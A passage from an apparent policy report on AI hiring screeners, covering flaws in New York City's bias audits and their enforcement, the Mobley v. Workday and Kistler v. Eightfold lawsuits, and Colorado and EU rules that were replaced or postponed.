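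Readers usually can't tell when an audit has pooled data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found results that seemed to come from the same analyses in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools sold by HireVue. Pooling is lawful and could plausibly explain the overlap, but the researchers couldn't confirm it.

If there isn't enough real data, an auditor may use test data. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used real applicants, and the rest didn't make the source clear. Some of the test data had no apparent connection with the tool. At least one audit used fake applicants whose scores came from a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 however biased the tool is.

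The median itself is a poor substitute for a cut-off. A tool can pass at the median and fail when an employer interviews only the top tenth, as the opening section showed. The error can also go the other way with language models, which often give many applicants the same round number. Take 100 men and 100 women with these scores:

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 85 or more | 20 | 15 |
| Exactly 80 | 60 | 70 |
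| 75 or less | 20 | 15 |

The median is 80, so only people who scored 85 or more count as above it. That gives women an impact ratio of 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, an apparent failure. But if the employer's cut-off is 80, the tool advances 85% of the women and 80% of the men.

Vendors and auditors have drawn confident conclusions from such data anyway. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

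### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller audited how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The fullest account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but other accounts give the same main figures.

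DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and how companies published the results. These findings are not rulings, and one company may account for several. Even so, the gap is hard to explain unless DCWP's review of the same documents was superficial. According to DLA Piper, DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

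The choice of companies was a bigger weakness than the review. Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers that had published audits, and DCWP took the companies from those lists. Every company on them had therefore at least tried to comply, and an employer that used a screener but published nothing could not have been among the 32.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received only two about automated hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). State auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general information line. Three quarters of their calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

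The number of complaints is probably low mainly because applicants don't know a screener assessed them. An employer that ignores the law doesn't send them a notice, so the people with the strongest grounds for complaint are the least likely to know they have them. Misrouted calls are a less likely explanation. Even if only a quarter of complaints got through, the two received would mean the public made about eight in two years, in a city with millions of workers.

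In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She also said that it had not received a significant number of complaints, but after the 311 tests, the low number can't count as evidence that employers were complying.

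DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its complaint instructions, train its staff, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits every year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the state auditors had identified. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It had little chance of finding such evidence, because it had received only two complaints and its sample was made up of companies that had published audits.

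Wright and colleagues had thought that DCWP lacked the power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law gives the agency this power but that the agency rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, DCWP could strengthen enforcement without a new law.

### What the city changed in 2026

The agency has more ambitious leadership and more money than it did during the Comptroller's review. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner around the start of 2026. In May he told the Council that DCWP was authorised to employ 561 people, the most in its history, although only 409 were working there (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*).

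Local Law 144 shows less sign of change. Levine's testimony listed settlements and lawsuits involving delivery apps, fast-food franchises, employment agencies and a car dealer, but none involving hiring tools. He said the first new posts would be for carrying out major new laws. In October, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing city laws, which could include Local Law 144.

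WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City*, a client alert from November 2026, reports that DCWP now has a research and analytics division and advises companies to prepare by making an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Law firms sell this kind of preparation, so their warnings are weak evidence of what DCWP will do. The new division could still make a big difference by comparing hundreds of employers' websites and job adverts, which the old complaint system never did.

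New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the one new measure the Council has passed on the subject, requires a study of how algorithms affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them. It doesn't change employers' duties, and it expires once the city delivers the report. A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP with an online complaint portal. The office could recommend enforcement but not issue fines. The bill was still awaiting a committee hearing in late May.

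### The case for the law

Despite these failures, the law exposed evidence that employers had normally kept private. Before it took effect, an applicant who suspected that a screening tool discriminated had almost no way to see its selection rates by race and sex. Gerchick and colleagues have combined the results of 116 audits into an open dataset. They could criticize the missing data and pooling only because the law forced some employers to publish audit results.

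The law also created a market for auditors. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* described the law as one of the first anywhere to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm. By late 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had identified 11 auditors, and the three busiest had produced 56% of the reports. Other cities could use these firms' experience in getting data from vendors and calculating results. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for unfavourable reports may lose business.

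There are also reasons for the law not to set a passing score. If it banned tools with ratios below 0.8, a vendor could pass by adding a few points to the scores of whichever group was behind, which would be disparate treatment. Such a rule would also ban some tools because of chance results in small groups. Publishing the ratio avoids both problems and leaves the judgement to courts, regulators and applicants. But they need informative figures to judge by, and a pooled ratio that omits a third of the applicants is often uninformative.

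The law may have had benefits that outsiders can't see, such as a vendor fixing a biased screener before its first audit. Wright and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Finding out would require results from employers that didn't publish them as well as from those that did.

### A yearly audit of a tool that changes

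The one-year limit depends on the date of the audit, not on the version of the model. If an auditor uses applications from January to December 2025 and finishes in February 2026, the employer can rely on the audit until February 2027. By then, the oldest applications will be 25 months old, and the vendor may have replaced the model several times.

A recent audit can contain even older data. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023 but could find 2024 successors for only 13 of them. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports, and others mixed old and new data. The audits didn't give version numbers or other information that would show whether a tool had changed substantially, so a reader who sees a ratio rise from 0.78 to 0.88 can't tell whether the vendor improved the model or the applicants were different.

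Mixing versions can hide a new problem. Suppose a screener advances 30% of men all year. It advances 27% of women for nine months, until the vendor switches models, and 21% for the last three. With equal numbers of applicants each month, the yearly rate for women is

(9 × 27% + 3 × 21%) / 12 = 25.5%

The impact ratio is 25.5 / 30 = 0.85, so the audit shows a pass. But the employer will use only the new model for the following year, and that model's ratio is 0.70.

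A lawyer could argue that a screener with a new model is a new tool, which needs its own audit before anyone uses it. The law would then cover model changes well, but an employer might not know that the model had changed. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) advises employers to require vendors to notify them of changes, so they would at least know when an old audit no longer describes their screener.

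Missing dates also make it impossible to calculate the audit delay for most of these tools. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find that date in 86% of the audits.

More frequent audits would face the applicant shortage described in the opening section, where an employer with 200 applicants a month needed more than eight months to collect enough data. Pooling data across employers would help, though it can hide a problem at one of them. If 20 such employers used the same screener, the vendor would have enough applicants within about two weeks of switching models. It could then publish pooled results for the new version, and add each employer's own ratio once that employer had enough applicants. But Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, even though only the vendor has all the data and knows when the model changed.

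## Mobley v. Workday: what a lawsuit can uncover

Rejected applicants can sue under federal discrimination law, though not under New York City's audit law, and a court can then order companies to hand over records they would not otherwise publish. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large vendor of hiring software, in February 2023. Nearly four years later, no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, and the two sides are still arguing about who can join the case and what data the plaintiffs can see.

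Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 on and that employers rejected him every time. His résumé showed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so software could have inferred his race and age. He sent one application, to Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

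A run of 100 rejections is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), Dayton's BIN 1340 reports that the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness, who testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through the platform in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. But if Mobley was applying for jobs with many applicants and had a 2% chance each time, his chance of getting no offers would be 13%. The quick reply from Unum suggests that software rejected him, though the software may only have applied a simple rule that Unum had set.

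The main steps in the case have been:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Mobley sues |
| January 19, 2024 | The court dismisses his first complaint but lets him amend it |
| July 12, 2024 | Disparate-impact claims go ahead on the theory that Workday is the employers' agent |
| May 16, 2025 | The court preliminarily certifies a nationwide age claim |
| July 29, 2025 | The court adds people whom Workday's HiredScore tools assessed |
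| March 6, 2026 | The court rules that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under age law |
| May 29, 2026 | A magistrate judge lets Workday keep its bias tests private |
| June 22, 2026 | Claims under California law go ahead |
| September 14, 2026 | The plaintiffs ask for class actions |
| November 10, 2026 | Workday opposes them and asks the court to break up the age collective |
| March 9, 2027 | Hearing on both requests |

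### When a vendor counts as an employer

Federal discrimination law mainly restricts employers and employment agencies, and Workday says it is neither. The court dismissed the first complaint because Mobley hadn't shown that Workday was an employment agency, according to Proskauer's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss*. His amended complaint also argued that Workday was an agent of the employers that used its software.

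The laws against race, age and disability discrimination all define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin held in July 2024 that an outside company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She relied partly on an older case in which a benefits administrator used mortality tables that gave men higher retirement payments. The administrator was liable because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer software that did the same calculation.

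Lin also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool screening out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. Without the agent theory, it appeared nobody would be liable.

The theory doesn't cover every software company. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet software took no part in the decision. In the insurance company example, a vendor would probably not be an agent if its software only rejected people who lacked a licence the company required, but it could be one if its own model rated the claims analyst a poor match and the company used that rating to reject her.

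The ruling doesn't address developers such as OpenAI. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model to a vendor could argue that no employer delegated hiring to it, although that argument would be weaker if the developer sold a hiring product directly.

Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so she decided only that Workday could be an agent if he proved them. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts showing that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. The EEOC had supported Mobley on the agent theory and also argued that Workday was an employment agency, according to the National Law Review. Lin rejected the employment agency argument because Workday allegedly screened candidates but didn't find them.

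Workday replies that its customers choose which features to use and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. However, recruiters who can overrule a score may still follow it. Workday also argues in its November 2026 filings that a court could decide only job by job whether it acted as an employer's agent (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The studies of human review give this argument some support, because they found very different levels of reliance on a tool's advice.

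The plaintiffs can now also pursue claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that, under the June 2026 ruling, an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, so applicants who live in other states can use California law too.

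### Why thousands of applicants can share a claim

Mobley's age claim concerns a tool that many employers used, whereas a suit against one employer usually involves the details of one job. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin allowed people aged 40 or over to join the claim if they had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them. The employer must also have received that result, unless Workday rejected the person automatically.

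These people applied for different jobs and had different qualifications, but their claims all depend on whether the tool put older applicants at a disadvantage. Lin reasoned that they can seek an order stopping the practice without showing they would have got the job, because their alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications could still affect who is entitled to money, but a court could decide that later, person by person.

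Preliminary certification had a low bar, and its only direct effect was that people who might qualify could receive a notice about the case. Each person has to opt in because this is a collective action, whereas a class action for damages normally includes everyone who fits the definition unless they leave. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform during the period, but only a little over 15,000 people have joined.

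Workday now argues that there is no evidence its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of them. According to its filing, the plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that hadn't. Those figures show that a rejection through Workday isn't enough to place someone in the collective. They also suggest that many frequent applicants encountered one of the features. If about 18% of employers used one, a person who applied to ten employers at random would have about an 87% chance of applying to at least one that did.

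The similar outcomes are weak evidence of whether the features discriminate. Suppose a feature cuts older applicants' chance of an offer from 8% to 6%. They would report rejection or silence 94% of the time with the feature on and 92% with it off. That difference would be hard to detect from a few thousand people's accounts of being turned down, especially since people who get jobs have less reason to join a lawsuit.

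Workday makes a stronger point when it warns against combining unlike employers. Suppose one employer advances 10% of applicants in every age group and another advances 50%. If 600 of 1,000 older applicants and 400 of 1,000 younger ones apply to the first employer, and the rest apply to the second, 26% of older applicants and 34% of younger ones advance overall. The impact ratio is 0.76, although neither employer treated older people differently. An expert can avoid this mistake by comparing applicants for the same job and then combining the results, but that requires data from each employer.

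Lin acknowledged that a tool's effects could vary between employers. She cited an earlier case against Costco, in which some regions showed no discrimination but the company's promotion practices still supported a nationwide analysis. At the next hearing, she will examine more closely whether the evidence supports treating Workday's tools the same way.

### Does age law protect applicants from disparate impact?

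Workday also argues that the whole age claim fails because the Age Discrimination in Employment Act doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. The Act bans practices that limit or classify an employer's "employees" in ways that harm people because of age, while the matching part of Title VII, which covers race and sex, also names applicants. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that this difference rules out such claims by applicants.

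Their decisions don't bind the court in California. Workday also argued that Congress had considered amending the law to cover applicants but had not done so, and that a 2024 Supreme Court ruling had ended courts' duty to defer to agencies such as the EEOC. Lin rejected both arguments in March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026). She wrote that the Supreme Court had turned down similar arguments about failed bills, and that judges could still find an agency's long-standing view persuasive.

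Bussing argues in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the ruling changed little because courts have accepted such claims for years. That understates the risk to the plaintiffs, since two appeals courts have rejected them. In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday take the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday could still raise it after a final judgment. If it won on that question, the federal age claim would fail even if the plaintiffs had proved a large disparity, though their race claims and their age claim under California law might survive.

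The president has ordered agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact cases, so the federal government is less likely to support applicants than it was in 2024, but the order doesn't prevent them from suing.

### Which tools are in dispute

The age-discrimination collective includes claims from more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so the oldest ones almost certainly concern earlier matching software. The court's 2024 and 2025 orders describe what the tools do but don't identify any of them as a language model.

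| Tool | What it does | What kind of software it is |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Extracts skills from a job advert and an application, then rates the match from "strong" to "low" | AI matching software; the orders don't give the model type |
| Spotlight | Measures how well an application fits a job | Matching software from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024 |
| Fetch | Suggests past applicants for open jobs | Candidate search software, also from HiredScore |
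| Assessment Connector | Learns employers' preferences, according to the plaintiffs; links to other companies' AI tools, according to Workday | Disputed |

Candidate Skills Match's published ratings could come from a language model's embeddings or from comparing skills against a fixed list. Workday says that two different companies built Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch and trained them on different data. If so, a finding of bias in one wouldn't establish bias in the others, let alone in a chat model that reads a whole résumé.

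In the court's *Order Re Hiredscore Dispute* (2025), Lin added the HiredScore tools to the age collective, even though Workday bought HiredScore after Mobley sued. She left differences between the algorithms to be considered at the decertification stage, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*. The agent theory would also apply to a language model, because it depends on what work an employer delegates, not on how the software does it.

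The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools use "pymetrics", the name of the vendor whose applications Bommasani and colleagues studied. Their findings show what researchers can learn from a vendor's records, but they aren't evidence against Workday's own matching tools.

### What discovery can obtain

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. Outside researchers can send fictional résumés to a language model, but they normally can't see how a finished product rated real applicants. In this case, Workday confirmed that it could identify which customers had enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, retrieve an applicant's Candidate Skills Match rating. It gave the plaintiffs a customer list in October 2025.

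Old ratings are especially useful because they can remain available after the model that produced them is retired. Researchers could no longer run GPT-3.5 to resolve the disagreement between their experiments, but a court doesn't need to rerun a retired screener if the employer kept the ratings and decisions.

Records from before and after an employer switched on a feature would be better still. Suppose the insurance company advanced 30% of younger applicants both before and after the switch, while the share of older applicants it advanced fell from 27% to 22%. The gap would have grown from 3 to 8 percentage points. If the jobs, recruiters and mix of applicants stayed much the same, the feature would be a plausible cause. Anyone outside the company would need its records to make this comparison.

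So far, the plaintiffs have struggled to get such data. Workday's contracts give employers ownership of their applicants' information (CDF Labor Law, 2026). For that reason, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled in May 2026 that Workday didn't have enough control over the data to be required to hand it over, even though the contracts let it release data under a court order. The plaintiffs can subpoena the employers instead, but some employers have told them to ask Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

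The plaintiffs' own lawyers caused some of the delay. In January 2026, Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. The court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) notes that they had sent no subpoenas in the three months since receiving the customer list, and apparently hadn't reviewed or even downloaded some of Workday's documents for several months.

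Workday now says the data obtained in discovery contains no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. This seriously weakens an age claim, though it isn't evidence that the tools are fair. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years or work history could stand in for age. These proxies would misclassify some people, such as a 50-year-old who graduated last year, and random errors of this kind would usually make a real age gap look smaller.

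### What stays sealed

The plaintiffs also asked for Workday's own bias tests. Beeler denied the request because Workday said its lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and it hadn't submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday had described its bias testing in a public fact sheet. Beeler held that Workday didn't give up its right to keep the tests private by mentioning them outside the lawsuit.

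A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests for bias without showing the results to people who accuse it of bias. Maatman and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies, recommend having lawyers direct such tests to keep them privileged. This protection is defensible because a company that had to reveal every bad result might stop testing. But it may also keep the best evidence about a screener out of court. Workday would probably lose the protection if it tried to use the results in its own defence.

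A year earlier, Workday had told the court that it had no record of which groups the people in its bias-evaluation data belonged to, according to the *Discovery Order* (2025). It could still have tested for bias, as it claims. For example, it could have run a paired-résumé audit, which needs no record of real applicants' race, or estimated people's groups from their names. Outsiders can't tell whether it did either without seeing the tests.

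Beeler did order Workday to produce federal compliance records about its own workforce, because the company uses the same AI tools to hire its staff. The records may show whether Workday knew of possible disparities. They are less useful for measuring the tool's effects, since one of the two sets, the annual EEO-1 report, counts employees by race and sex but doesn't include their ages or any data on rejected applicants.

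### Kistler v. Eightfold

Applicants may be able to use consumer-reporting law to see their own records without first proving discrimination. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, rely on this law, which was written for businesses such as credit bureaus and background-check companies. They allege that Eightfold, a hiring-software vendor, compiled reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent. According to HR Dive, they also allege that the company took personal information from unverified outside sources and ranked people by their "likelihood of success".

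Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer needs an applicant's written permission to obtain a consumer report on her. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer has to give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can also request her file from the company that compiled the report and dispute mistakes. If a parser had wrongly recorded a three-year gap in the claims analyst's career, she could find the error and have it corrected, perhaps before the job went to someone else.

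The main legal question is whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, which broadly means a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. The allegation about outside sources matters because, if Eightfold only analysed résumés that applicants had sent to an employer, it could argue that it was just processing the employer's own files. The law also lets agencies withhold "risk scores or predictors" when someone asks for her file, so an applicant might see the facts about her but not her ranking. She could still learn her ranking from the copy of the report that the employer has to provide, if the report included it.

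| | Mobley v. Workday | Kistler v. Eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | The tools disadvantage protected groups | The vendor made secret reports on applicants |
| What the plaintiffs must show | A disparity that the tools caused | That the law covers the reports and someone broke its rules |
| Data needed | Results for many applicants, by group | Mainly how the vendor made and used the reports |
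| What winning could give applicants | Money and changes to the tools | Money, notice, and a chance to see and correct reports |

Kistler's approach avoids the problem of missing age data, which has held back Mobley's, but a report on one person can't show how a screener treats a group. If thousands of applicants received their reports and shared them, researchers could compare rankings by age, race or sex. These volunteers might not be typical of all applicants, but the researchers would have results from the live product without needing the vendor's permission.

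## Colorado and the European Union: rules replaced or postponed before they applied

A court can examine a screening tool only after the tool has rejected people. In 2024, Colorado and the European Union each passed a law that would have required vendors and employers to check for discrimination earlier, and to keep checking while the tool was in use. By December 2026, neither law's hiring rules had applied. Colorado replaced its law less than seven weeks before the start date, and the EU postponed its hiring rules six days before they were due to apply.

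### Colorado's first law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and several other important matters. Its central rule required vendors and employers, which the act calls developers and deployers, to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful treatment and unlawful impact, and the protected traits included age and disability, which New York City's audits leave out.

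An employer needed a programme for managing these risks and an impact assessment, a written analysis of the tool's purpose, data and risks of discrimination. It had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The vendor had to tell employers how it had tested the tool for discrimination before selling it. Any vendor or employer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Employers with fewer than 50 staff could skip the programme and the assessment if they met certain conditions.

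Colorado's rule would have required employers to reassess a tool within 90 days of a modification, but only if the change created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. An employer whose vendor had replaced the model might not have foreseen that risk until someone tested the new one, which was the purpose of the assessment. Ninety days is also long compared with the time between model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 98 days after GPT-5, so an employer that switched to GPT-5 on release day could have finished its assessment, using the full 90 days, only eight days before the next version came out.

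The act didn't require a bias audit either. An employer had to analyse the risk of discrimination and list any metrics it used, but it could do both without comparing selection rates. The attorney general could demand to see the assessment, but the public couldn't get it from the state through an open-records request. The act might have led to a lot of private testing without shortening the audit delay, which ends only when somebody publishes a test.

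### Why Colorado gave it up

Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Lawmakers postponed it to June 2026 in an August 2025 special session, which gave them time to revise it, according to StateScoop. Technology companies had objected to its cost and its effect on innovation. Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser also had reservations, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* quotes their concern about a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation".

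In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the act, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact. But the act covered only "unlawful" impact, so this objection is about as strong as the general argument against disparate-impact law. The department also objected that the act exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. That exemption covered using AI solely to widen an applicant pool, which is less troubling than favouring one applicant over another, though a court might have worried about how broadly it applied.

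Weiser, whose office would have enforced the act, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case. On April 27, a magistrate judge shielded companies from penalties until after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Polis signed the replacement law 17 days later.

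The complaint that the duties were vague was partly justified. The act referred employers to existing frameworks for managing AI risk, including one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but these frameworks don't set a maximum acceptable callback gap. Even a careful employer could therefore have done a lot of work without knowing whether it was enough.

### What replaced it

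The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions from January 1, 2027, although xAI's lawsuit could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The two acts compare as follows:

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Vendor and employer | None |
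| Risk programme | Employer | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly and after substantial modifications | None |
| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Vendor's information for employers | Included how it had tested for discrimination | Known risks and limitations, with no account of bias tests |
| Notice to applicants | Before the decision, directly if possible | Before the decision; a prominent public notice is enough |
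| Explanation of a rejection | Main reasons, the AI's role, and the data's type and source | The AI's role, within 30 days; more on request |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores or opinions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Both acts give applicants individual rights, but only the first required companies to check their screeners for discrimination. The 2026 act has no equivalent of the earlier duty of care. It states that vendors and employers may be liable for discrimination, but that liability comes from the state's existing anti-discrimination laws.

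The liability section could still matter to vendors, whose liability under federal law is being contested in the Workday case. If a Colorado court finds a vendor 70% at fault for discrimination and the employer 30%, it must divide responsibility in those proportions. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their contracts immediately, because the act voids clauses that make one side pay for the other's discrimination. A vendor therefore has a financial reason to test its screener, even without a duty to do so.

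The new act also covers more screeners than New York City's law. It applies to a tool only if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. A score that counts for slightly less than another criterion falls outside the New York law but probably inside Colorado's. Colorado exempts tools that only summarise applications for a human reader, but the exemption doesn't cover recommendations or inferences that influence the decision, so a summary that ends with a judgement of the candidate's fit might not qualify.

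The act doesn't cover a general-purpose developer such as OpenAI if a vendor builds the developer's model into a screener without the developer's actual knowledge. But the vendor has to tell employers about a material update within "a reasonable time". Material updates include new versions and changed model parameters that are likely to affect the tool's output, so replacing the language model would normally count. The vendor also has to keep version identifiers and change logs for three years. These rules don't require anyone to retest the tool, but the employer would know that its old audit covered a different model.

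### What a rejected applicant can do

Suppose the claims analyst applies in Colorado in 2027 and the screener's score of 68 leads to her rejection. Within 30 days, the company has to describe the decision and the screener's part in it. If she asks, it must also tell her the tool's name, vendor, and version number if it has one, and the types and sources of data the tool used, as far as the vendor has supplied this information. New York's published audits leave out the version number.

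She could then correct the three-year gap that the parser wrongly added to her work history. But the act no longer entitles her to the main reasons for the decision, so she might learn that the company relied on a score without learning why she got 68. She can't demand a correction to the score, though she can ask a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have training, authority to overrule the result and access to the evidence, and must not default to the software's output. These conditions address some of the weaknesses that the studies of human review found. But the act sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the company to hold the job open.

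"Commercially reasonable" could become as contentious as "reasonable care" was. If the company rejects 850 people and 5% of them ask for a review, the reviews take about seven hours at ten minutes each. If half ask, they take 71 hours, and the company may argue that this is not commercially reasonable.

Reviews on request also do little to close a gap between groups, and no applicant would see that gap in the explanation of her own rejection. The earlier screener advanced 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women. If 5% of the rejected applicants asked for a review and the reviewer reinstated a fifth of them, about seven more men and eight more women would advance, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.80 to 0.81.

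### Enforcement in Colorado

Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. He normally has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. For the first year, lawmakers gave his department $46,190 and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time post, or about 16 hours a week, to cover jobs, housing, loans, insurance and the act's other subjects.

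The attorney general also has to adopt detailed rules by the day the act takes effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding and that the state hasn't published an estimate of the costs. Both complaints are fair, but the promise is also bad for applicants, because employers can infer from it that ordinary violations will probably go unpunished. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

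OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini, a widely used model, two months after Colorado passed its first act, and plans to retire it two weeks after the second takes effect. Until January 2027, an employer could use the model to screen applicants in Colorado without having any duties to them under either act.

### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, classes recruitment tools as high-risk, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. It calls vendors "providers" and employers "deployers". Their main duties will be:

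| Subject | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Data and bias | Examine training and test data for likely biases, and act to prevent and reduce them | Use relevant, representative input data where it controls them |
| Human oversight | Design the tool so that people can understand and override it | Assign trained people with the authority to do so |
| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
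| Information | Explain the tool's accuracy and limits to employers | Tell applicants and workers' representatives about the tool |
| After release | Monitor performance and report serious incidents | Monitor use and report risks |

Vendors will also have to register their tools in a public database and include the instructions for use. Those instructions must cover the tool's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". This could give outsiders useful test results, but the qualifier could also let vendors publish little. A vendor of hiring software can normally certify its own compliance, whereas New York City requires an independent auditor.

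### Why the EU waited

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The regulation came into force on July 27, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The EU said it postponed the duties mainly because technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late.

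The AI Act requires vendors to look for bias but doesn't specify how many applicants to test or how large a gap matters. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in these details, and the law presumes that a vendor that follows them complies with the Act. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025. Part of the delay is probably because these bodies work by consensus, and agreement on an acceptable level of bias is hard to reach.

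According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission first proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027. The final law starts them on that date. Companies can now plan around it, but applicants won't get the protections sooner if the standards are ready early.

The missing standards are a good reason to postpone certification, because a vendor can't follow a standard that doesn't exist, but they are a weaker reason to postpone testing. Gao and colleagues didn't need a European standard for their name experiment, and a vendor could run a similar one cheaply. The EU could have delayed certification and still required vendors to run such a test and report the results.

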